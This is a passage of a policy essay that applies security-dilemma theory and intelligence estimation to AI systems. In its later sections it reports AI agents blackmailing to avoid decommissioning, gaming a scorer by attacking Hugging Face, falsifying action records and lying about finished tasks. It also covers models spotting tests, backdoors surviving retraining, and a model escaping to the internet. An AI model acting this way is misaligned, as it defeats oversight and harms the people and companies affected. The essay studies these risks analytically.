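The first reaction comes from the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures make the other less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts it with safety at home, where bars on the windows alarm only burglars. Britain needed a navy that could keep its sea lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let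 the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany was building its navy against Britain but the British often overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

The dilemma gets worse when officials don't notice it. In 1949 Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that a country which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of guilt, not fear.

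### Deterrence or spiral?

In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how governments bring on wars they wanted to avoid. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, summarises them. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to an adversary and expects better behaviour. The adversary concludes that threats work, demands more, and ignores later warnings that turn out to be serious. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes an adversary and expects it to give way. The adversary becomes frightened or angry and grows more aggressive, so the government decides it was too mild and punishes the adversary again.

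The same measure can therefore prevent a war or help to cause one. The table gives invented chances of war.

| Measure | Adversary would exploit weakness | Adversary is afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Build up forces | 5% | 15% |
| Hold back | 20% | 5% |

A planner who cares only about avoiding war should choose the build-up when the probability that the adversary would exploit weakness is above 0.4. In reality, as noted in the handout, both policies sometimes work and sometimes neither does.

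The handout suggests several tests for choosing between firmness and conciliation. Firmness is safest when the adversary knowingly has larger aims than it admits, because it will read any concession as weakness. Concessions are also riskier if the adversary's claims are illegitimate, if it is strong enough to believe its threats won the concession, or if what it is asking for would help it take more later. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that doesn't think of itself as one, such as Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. Most of these tests still require the planner to estimate the adversary's intentions.

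### How much trust does restraint need?

A simple game between two states shows how fear alone can produce an arms race. These are the payoffs for a state that prefers both sides to hold back.

| Own choice | Other side holds back | Other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

We call the other side trustworthy if it has the same preferences, and let *t* be the probability that it is. We assume for now that a trustworthy state will hold back and a hostile one will arm. Holding back is then worth 4*t* on average, and arming is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 + *t*. Holding back is at least as good as arming when 4*t* ≥ 2 + *t*, that is, when *t* ≥ 2/3.

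Suppose both states are trustworthy, but each sees only a 0.6 probability that the other is. Both will arm and get a payoff of 2, although both could have had 4. Neither has made a mistake in its reasoning or wants anything the other has. If officials on each side then assume that a peaceful state would not have armed, they will trust each other even less.

The threshold of 2/3 is also too low if a trustworthy state might arm out of fear. If it would hold back only 80 percent of the time, *t* has to be at least 0.83. A hostile state does better by arming whether or not its neighbour does, so its choice doesn't depend on trust.

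Planners can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. In March 1903 a British army memorandum discussed a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. Since Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built, the memorandum favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

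### Measures that protect without threatening

Now suppose a state builds defences that raise its payoff from 0 to 1 if it holds back and the other side arms. Holding back is then worth 4*t* + 1(1 − *t*) = 1 + 3*t*, and the threshold falls to 1/2. If both states do this, their trust of 0.6 is enough for both to hold back.

This is why planners value such measures. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what the other side does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to reveal its aims, because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait, so it interfered in their affairs much earlier.

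The defences help only if they do not make the other side more vulnerable. Suppose they would also shield an attack, so that the other side's payoff for holding back while the defender arms falls from 0 to −2. The other side now compares 4*t* − 2(1 − *t*) with 2 + *t*, and the trust it needs in order to hold back rises from 2/3 to 4/5. If its trust is 0.7, it would have held back before the defences went up but will now arm.

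Jervis identifies two conditions that determine whether a state can protect itself without this effect. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If territory is easier to hold than to take, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and an arms race dies down. The other is whether weapons for defence differ from weapons for attack. Fortifications and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's land, so a state that relies mostly on them poses little threat to others. The naval agreements of 1922 applied a similar idea to the Pacific. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands there, which made it harder for each country to attack the other's home waters.

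Both conditions are difficult to judge. Before 1914 most European leaders thought attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt needed them to attack Israel in 1973. Hitler's forts also looked defensive, but his foreign minister expected them to weaken France's influence in Central Europe by keeping its army out of Germany. Among countries with nuclear weapons, protecting cities can threaten others, because a country that no longer fears retaliation can attack more safely.

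Jervis accepts that no simple definition separates offensive from defensive weapons. But he reports that most delegations to the interwar disarmament conferences, which Rosato cites as a failure, agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Their agreement is a reasonable basis for judging at least some measures.

A larger defensive advantage may not always be better, either. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states did best when defence had a large advantage. As the advantage shifted towards attack, their welfare fell and then partly recovered.

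### Reassurance in stages

Andrew Kydd, one of the scholars who disputed Rosato's pessimism, showed that two trustworthy states can identify each other even if they begin with very little trust. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests his model. The states play two rounds with different stakes. A state can signal that it is trustworthy by holding back in the first round, because a hostile state would give up a chance to exploit the other by doing so.

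For example, suppose two states play two rounds with the payoffs above, and *t* is 0.4, too low for restraint in a single round. Each state expects a trustworthy opponent to hold back in the first round and a hostile one to arm. In the second round, trustworthy states hold back only if both sides did so in the first, and hostile states arm. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by the stakes in the left-hand column, and a hostile state's 4 and 3 are swapped. The table gives the average total for both rounds.

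| First-round stakes | Trustworthy: hold back | Trustworthy: arm | Hostile: hold back | Hostile: arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 1.25 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

In Kydd's model, when the first round's stakes are low, even a hostile state holds back so that it can exploit a trusting opponent in the second round, and its opponent learns little from its restraint. When the stakes are high, even a trustworthy state is too frightened to hold back. When the stakes are between 0.5 and 1, only trustworthy states hold back, so each side learns whether the other is trustworthy. Such a range exists at any level of trust, but the first step has to be smaller when trust is lower.

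People trust each other less readily than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a version of the game for small sums of money. As predicted, medium stakes worked best. The share of cooperative signals that came from trustworthy players rose from under 60 percent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 percent at the highest. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, pairs of trustworthy players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with medium stakes. Heads of government may behave differently from students playing for a dollar, but it is hard to see why leaders with far more to lose would be quicker to trust.

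Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence has the advantage, every state tends to choose defensive forces, so choosing them is weak evidence of a state's motives. A state would have to make large concessions to show that its motives are peaceful. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage. Defences that make restraint safe can therefore also make it less informative, and a planner may have to accept being safe but still unsure of the adversary's intentions.

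### Estimates that treated Soviet aims as given

American estimators rarely asked how Moscow would react to American policy. Garthoff writes that, with rare exceptions, they treated Soviet intentions and capabilities as "given", even when they admitted that their view of them was subjective. They did not consider that Soviet programmes might be partly a response to American ones, or that an American estimate could lead to new American weapons and so help create the threat it described. He attributes this partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive. Estimators could not say plainly that Soviet leaders also had defensive reasons to arm until the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the older habit returned as Soviet missile forces grew in the late 1970s.

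The early CIA's ban on analysing American policy probably made this problem worse. A planner could use the resulting estimates to judge the threat as it stood before a build-up, but not the threat that would exist after it.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed a war in Europe that escalated to nuclear strikes on the Soviet bloc. The exercise, Able Archer 83, was part of an annual series, but relations with the Soviet Union were unusually bad that year. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

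The claim that Moscow nearly went to war rests largely on the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled telegrams, sent on 8 or 9 November, suggesting that Moscow feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. American intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate of May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. But in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger", though it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

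Some documents support the alarmed view. Pickrell (2021), in *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war*, reported that newly released papers described Soviet preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". Just after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018). His warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moscow was also trying to turn opinion against the new missiles.

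Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using East European and Soviet records, that Soviet-bloc leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike. RYaN, the intelligence project that supposedly raised the alarm, was still at the research stage. Its planners wanted computers to combine signs of a coming attack, such as full car parks at government offices and the mass slaughter of livestock, but did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals had not taken RYaN seriously. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union during the exercise, had said privately that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. A month after Pickrell's report, Miles still rejected the story in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

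Miles has the better evidence on what political leaders thought, although the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Some forces may have gone on alert as a precaution without their leaders expecting an attack, so the documents that Pickrell reported do not necessarily contradict him. The evidence for a near-war is weak, but the evidence that the American build-up frightened Moscow is much stronger. Miles himself describes Soviet-bloc fears that accurate new missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons on the ground and that Reagan's planned missile defences, the equivalent of the shield in the trust game, would stop the rest.

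During the exercise, Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs that Soviet-bloc forces were on higher alert and chose not to match it. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits this decision with preventing further escalation. The decision was sensible whether Soviet leaders were frightened or calm. If they were frightened, a matching alert could have confirmed their fears, and if they were calm, there was no attack to deter. It would have been a mistake only if they were planning an attack of their own, which neither side of the dispute suggests.

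Reagan seems to have come to believe that Soviet fear was real. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one. He later recalled realising that many Soviet officials saw the United States as a potential aggressor. The 1984 estimate still largely discounted this fear, because it treated a lack of imminent danger and a lack of real fear as nearly the same thing.

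### Hostile adversaries and distant threats

Some adversaries are hostile whatever the other side does. British leaders in the 1930s understood the security dilemma well. Many believed that better diplomacy could have avoided the First World War, and they assumed that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances. Jervis thinks their policy of appeasement would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but it was disastrous against Hitler.

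In the trust game, a state that is certain its adversary is hostile should arm even if it has good defences, because arming has a payoff of 2 and holding back a payoff of 1. But the defences cut the loss from wrongly trusting a hostile state from 2 to 1, so they are useful to planners who disagree about the adversary, as long as the defences do not also shield an attack.

States often cooperate with rising powers without knowing what those powers will want once they are strong. David Edelstein, a political scientist, attributes this to leaders' time horizons. Cooperation brings benefits now, while the threat is distant and may never appear, so leaders who care mainly about the near future put off competing.

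Suppose trade with a rising power is worth 2 a year for ten years, but it also makes that power stronger, and there is a 0.30 chance that the power will then turn hostile and cause an extra loss of 80. Over the full period, trade brings a gain of 20 and an expected loss of 24, for a net expected loss of 4. A leader who looks only five years ahead sees a gain of 10. Neither calculation includes the chance that refusing to trade would itself make the rising power hostile, which could make trade the better choice.

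Edelstein's explanation means that cooperation is not good evidence of trust. A government may trade with a rising power for years while privately believing there is a substantial chance that the power will become an enemy.

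## What in a threat estimate carries over when the possible adversary is an AI system?

Every method described so far assumes an adversary that wants something, but analysts disagree about whether there is one in the case of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts the debate into three camps, which differ mainly over who the actor is.

People in the "mirage" camp think AI is a limited technology that companies have oversold. They see the only actors as the people who build, sell and buy it, and the dangers as fraud, a financial bubble and systems that don't work. The "normal technology" camp compares AI to electricity. It sees the actor as a person using AI, or an institution that has reorganised its work around AI, and worries about misuse and misplaced trust. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems whose abilities and motives no longer follow directly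 from what any human intended, and it is the only camp that treats AI itself as a possible adversary.

### The case against treating AI as an actor

The Federation's report, funded by the Future of Life Institute, uses the formula "Threat = Intent × Capability" as a rule of thumb. Taken literally, the formula means that a system with no intentions poses no threat, however capable it is. This fits the view of the first two camps, who look for intent in the person using the system.

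Skeptics of treating AI systems as adversaries argue that people readily see a mind behind fluent language, and that a model trained on human writing can produce sentences about wanting to survive without wanting anything. They also argue that a model may solve a hard programming problem and then fail a very similar one, so it is unlikely to carry out a long and careful plot. They worry that officials who prepare for such a plot may neglect the bad purchases and unreliable systems that are already doing harm.

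Sceptics also dispute the experiments. In 2025 Anthropic put leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send email. One model learned that it was about to be decommissioned and that an executive was having an affair, and leading models regularly resorted to blackmail in such scenarios. Sceptics object that the researchers supplied the goal, the threat and the means. Threat estimates have long distinguished capability from intention, and an experiment of this kind shows that a model can blackmail someone, but not that it is likely to do so unprompted.

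The autonomous power camp also argues from theory that almost any ambitious aim gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so systems with very different aims might all seek power as a means to achieve them. But the argument applies only to systems that hold an ambitious aim steadily, and the sceptics doubt that AI systems would.

The claim that AI is too limited to do serious damage has become hard to defend. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The normal technology camp can still explain the attack without treating the agents as adversaries. OpenAI had unknowingly set many of the agents impossible tasks, given them shared software that let them communicate, and switched off some safeguards for the test.

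A planner doesn't have to settle the dispute. Intention, as defined at the start, includes what an actor would do under certain conditions, and a tester can look for those conditions without deciding whether the system "wants" anything. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper from a Washington research institute, separates misalignment from ordinary unreliability by what happens as the system improves. Better capabilities will reduce a targeting system's mistakes, but if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things, they will help it to hit them.

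### States and AI systems compared

| | Foreign government | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Outsiders estimate it from a distance | Testers can run the system, but may miss what it can do with new tools or other agents |
| Aims | Leaders may hide them or not have decided | They may be absent, inconsistent or different from what the developer meant to instil |
| Evidence | Mostly statements, acts and weapons | Also written reasoning, internal workings and repeated trials |
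| Changing the aims | Indirect, through deterrence or reassurance | Direct, through retraining, which may only hide the problem |
| Unity | Officials can disagree, refuse or leak | Many copies may respond alike |

A tester can give an AI system the same task a thousand times and count how often it succeeds, whereas an intelligence agency cannot make a foreign army rehearse an invasion. But the Federation warns that a high score may reflect a narrower skill than the test is meant to measure, and that a low score may miss dangers that appear only when someone connects the model to tools. Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they can do together. The agents in July appear to have jointly reached some results that none could have reached alone. As Smith argued about armies, what a system can achieve also depends on the defences it meets.

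Aims are harder to compare. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, so thousands of successful runs gave no evidence about which the agent had learned. Unlike a government that conceals its plans, the agent wasn't hiding anything. A model may also have no settled aim for a situation unlike any in its training, which would make the aim a mystery in Nye's terms, not a secret.

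The planner's great advantage is access to the system. Developers can read the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer, and they can change a model's internal workings to see how its behaviour changes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Developers can rerun training to test such an explanation, whereas Kennan could only guess at what had formed Soviet leaders.

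Retraining can fail to remove unwanted behaviour. CNAS reports that Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further training meant to remove it. Training a model not to write about cheating may teach it to cheat without writing about it. The model's aim would then be unchanged, and the developer would have worse evidence of it.

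An AI adversary may consist of many copies of one model, whereas governments and armies consist of different people. Suppose each of 1,000 officials independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of joining a plot. On average one will join, and the other 999 may notice and report it. If 1,000 copies of a model with the same odds all respond alike, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they all join and none reports it.

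Real copies lie somewhere in between. METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already using an unauthorised message board before the July attack quickly joined in. Most were copies of one experimental model, but they were also recruiting one another, so the figure doesn't show how alike isolated copies would be. At least one agent refused, and readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* picked out its written reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious.

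### What good behaviour in a test can prove

A government that wants to look peaceful has to keep up the appearance for years, often giving something up to do so, but a model that can recognise a test only has to behave well during the test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that recognition of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in an experimental training run. CNAS reports that in some tests of misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 showed signs of suspecting a test less than 10 percent of the time, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so over 80 percent of the time.

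By Bayes' rule, passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is well aligned if a misaligned model could recognise the test. In an invented example, a model has a 0.30 probability of being misaligned. A well-aligned model passes the test 98 percent of the time. A misaligned one also passes 98 percent of the time if it recognises the test, but only 40 percent of the time if it does not.

| Share of tests that a misaligned model recognises | Probability of misalignment after one pass |
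|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15 |
| 20.6% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.27 |

Passing a test halves the probability that a model is misaligned if the model had a 2 percent chance of recognising the test, but barely changes it if that chance was 80 percent. In the second case, further tests help only if the model fails to recognise some of them. Developers also lose a way to measure progress, because a new model that misbehaves less than the last one may have better aims or may just be better at spotting tests.

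Many tests are artificial, so recognising one is not in itself a sign of bad intent. It becomes a problem if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that this happens. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more. This is one thing a developer can do that an intelligence agency can't, since an agency has no way to suppress a foreign leader's awareness of being watched.

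Testers can also make their tests look more like ordinary use. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations resembling real users' conversations, the model still sometimes invented facts and citations, or said it had done things it had not, while its written reasoning showed otherwise. This behaviour is much less serious than blackmail, but it is better evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

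### METR's judgment of motive

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest yet to a traditional threat estimate of AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' defences.

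METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks. METR knew of no flagrant acts aimed at gaining long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This finding about motive is more useful than a general statement that the systems are or aren't hostile, because it identifies the kind of situation that leads to trouble. But the report's word "plausibly" is as vague as "serious possibility" was in the 1951 estimate, and a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards would want to know the odds METR had in mind.

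Before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had set them a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible in about 30 to 40 percent of the tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

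The judgment is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. It also fits the circumstances. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They had found another way to produce the code that proved success, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up that check. As with Putin's expectations about Ukraine, an observer who knew the facts but not what the agents believed could not have explained the attack.

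Wanting a high score does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate during training. That may be the reason, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose.

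This is still better evidence of motive than most intelligence agencies get. It resembles a transcript of an adversary's private deliberations, and the agents do not seem to have written it for an audience. They made small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records of their actions, but showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning, so the models have had less incentive to learn to disguise it.

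METR could not read millions of words in six days, however, so it left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. METR found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the copies had misled it. OpenAI set the dates METR investigated, could remove non-public information from the report, and did not let METR question the main model involved. METR says that no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions.

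If METR is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had narrow aims and no particular hostility to the company or to people in general, and pursuing those aims led them to attack. A traditional estimate would have treated such limited aims as reassuring.

### What does a "low" rating mean?

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it and what they found. The sections on alignment are in effect estimates of the model's intentions. They report how often the model did certain things in certain situations, and the developer may then sum up the danger in a word such as "low".

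Turning measurements into a risk rating takes a good deal of judgment. The podcaster Robert Wiblin quotes the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reports that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 and 10 percent for the two models before it. He notes that companies report much lower rates of cheating overall, because models cheat heavily only when tasks are very hard or impossible. The overall risk could therefore be low if users rarely set such tasks. But OpenAI accidentally set many of them in July, so a developer can easily misjudge how often they will arise.

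"Low" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the model seldom tries to do harm, that it would fail if it tried, or that somebody would stop it. Only the first is a judgment about intention. A customer who removes the safeguards needs to know which meaning the developer intended, and separating means, motive and opportunity, as METR does, would make that clear.

A card that rates a likelihood as "low" should also give the event, the period and the odds. Most people would call a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehavior per task low, but at that rate a model that carries out a million tasks a day would misbehave 100 times a day.

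The companies that develop AI also judge its dangers, choose the safeguards and sell the product. Governments at least try to separate judging a danger from choosing the safeguards. CNAS notes that outsiders struggle to judge whether a company's alignment work is adequate. METR needed the companies' consent for access, and any of the four companies in its first assessment could have withdrawn without the public being told.

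### The model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat AI models as it treats employees who have access to secrets. Pentagon staff already use models on classified networks, and the department's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not establish what models will do in real use.

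A large advantage of treating an AI model as a possible insider threat is that an agency can take precautions without settling whether the model has intentions. The official American definition of an insider threat covers harm that someone with authorised access does "wittingly or unwittingly". Even someone who doubts that models have intentions could agree that a faulty system shouldn't have access to every file. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past both the tests and the monitors.

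Calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people overstates the similarity. The harm may be the same, but many of the usual precautions depend on human circumstances. Investigators look into an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, and the prospect of prison deters some people who pass the vetting. A model has no debts, and nobody knows whether a threat of punishment would affect it as intended. In Anthropic's experiment, the threat of decommissioning contributed to the blackmail.

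Agencies often require two people to approve a dangerous action, but this safeguard can be weaker if both approvers are copies of the same AI model. If two people each have a 1 percent chance of approving the action improperly, and they decide independently, the chance that both do so is 0.01 percent. If two copies of a model each have that same 1 percent chance but respond identically, the chance that both approve improperly is still 1 percent. Pairing the model with a person or a quite different model would be safer.

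Limiting what a model can access works whatever its aims are, so it is probably the most useful part of the comparison. But the limits sacrifice more usefulness as models improve. CNAS expects growing pressure to lift them, because a model that analyzes well is more valuable with more data, and one that plans well is more valuable when connected to command systems. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 already states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Like NSC 68, it ranks one hard-to-measure danger above another.

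### Can Kennan's method be applied to AI?

The note *Why the Kennan Analogy Is Not a Metaphor* (2026) proposes that Kennan's method also carries over to AI. It describes the method as finding the structural causes of an adversary's behaviour, working out which futures those causes could produce, and choosing a policy that holds up in all of them. For AI, it identifies the causes as improving algorithms and scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. It recommends tying safeguards to levels of capability.

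The policy may be sensible, but the comparison leaves out the main part of Kennan's argument. He used the Soviet Union's circumstances to explain what its leaders wanted. Scaling laws help forecast what AI systems will be able to do, but not how they will use those abilities. The method as described is a capability forecast, closer to the calculation behind the 1954 date than to the Long Telegram.

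A better application would start from how developers train their models. CNAS explains that a growing share of recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task. This reinforces anything that earns a high score, including finding loopholes and avoiding detection. A planner who reasoned from this in early 2026 could have expected agents given impossible tasks to go to great lengths to fool the scorer, as they did in July. That is only one success, easily selected in hindsight, but it suggests that planners can learn something about an AI system's aims from structural reasoning.

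Inferring a model's aims from its training can't supply much detail about them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models that were more capable than their predecessors but misbehaved less, so the pressure towards cheating does not always make a more capable model behave worse. The estimator also has to begin again each time the developer changes the training, whereas Kennan could expect the Soviet system to have much the same character from one year to the next.

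## How do AI developers and governments turn estimates of AI capability into measures?

Developers can test what a model can do more reliably than what it will try to do, so the leading companies tie many of their precautions to capability. In 2023 Anthropic adopted what it calls conditional, or "if-then", commitments, which required it to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a way to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

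An if-then commitment needs a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard to apply if it has. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon is at the "High" level, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards against misuse. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new weapon is at the "Critical" level, and needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

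OpenAI's commitment is close to capabilities-based planning in defence, because OpenAI doesn't have to find a terrorist, or show that a model has dangerous aims, before it acts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a commitment settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when they will need to.

A model's aims matter again once it is capable enough. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that could make a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, a developer may be able to argue that its model could not do this unnoticed. As that argument weakens, the developer will probably also need evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage, which is much harder to get.

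### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber attacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing.

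"Cannot rule out" is a low threshold for taking precautions. Like NSC 68, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects no harm. However, OpenAI's precautions were unlikely to provoke anyone. The company isolated its test environments, restricted network access, monitored Astra whenever it worked as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls.

The framework's instruction for the Critical level is stricter and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Smaller training runs and some work on Astra continued. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level and was still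 writing the new standards, but this means that the company decided for itself how much development it had to stop. The pause was also partly a response to the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra, so it is hard to say how much the threshold alone would have achieved.

OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

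OpenAI planned for two dangers, a malicious user and a model that acts without permission. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to get around the restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. OpenAI therefore also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse.

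To address the second danger, OpenAI added monitors that can stop a task and tested Astra on a simulation of the hardest tasks from July's evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a misaligned model that recognised the simulation could have got the same result.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning. So the highest threshold in the framework led to weeks of delay, more monitoring and restricted access to some capabilities, but it did not prevent the model's release.

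A model's action, rather than a new finding about what it could do, caused the next halt. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a network configuration fault to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's account. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

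In November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI argues that releasing the model lets defenders fix such flaws before attackers find them.

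### Whose threshold, and who decides?

The companies disagree about which capabilities should trigger measures, and at what level. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 framework with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for new threats | Two thresholds, for known and for new threats |
| Cyber attacks | Two thresholds | None |
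| Sabotage by the AI system | No threshold, but a subject of research | One threshold |
| Automated AI research | Critical if progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, or if an AI agent is a superhuman researcher | Reached if a model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |

An AI system that doubled the pace of research might cross Anthropic's last threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. A government that wanted to act when AI crossed a threshold for automated research would first have to choose which threshold to use.

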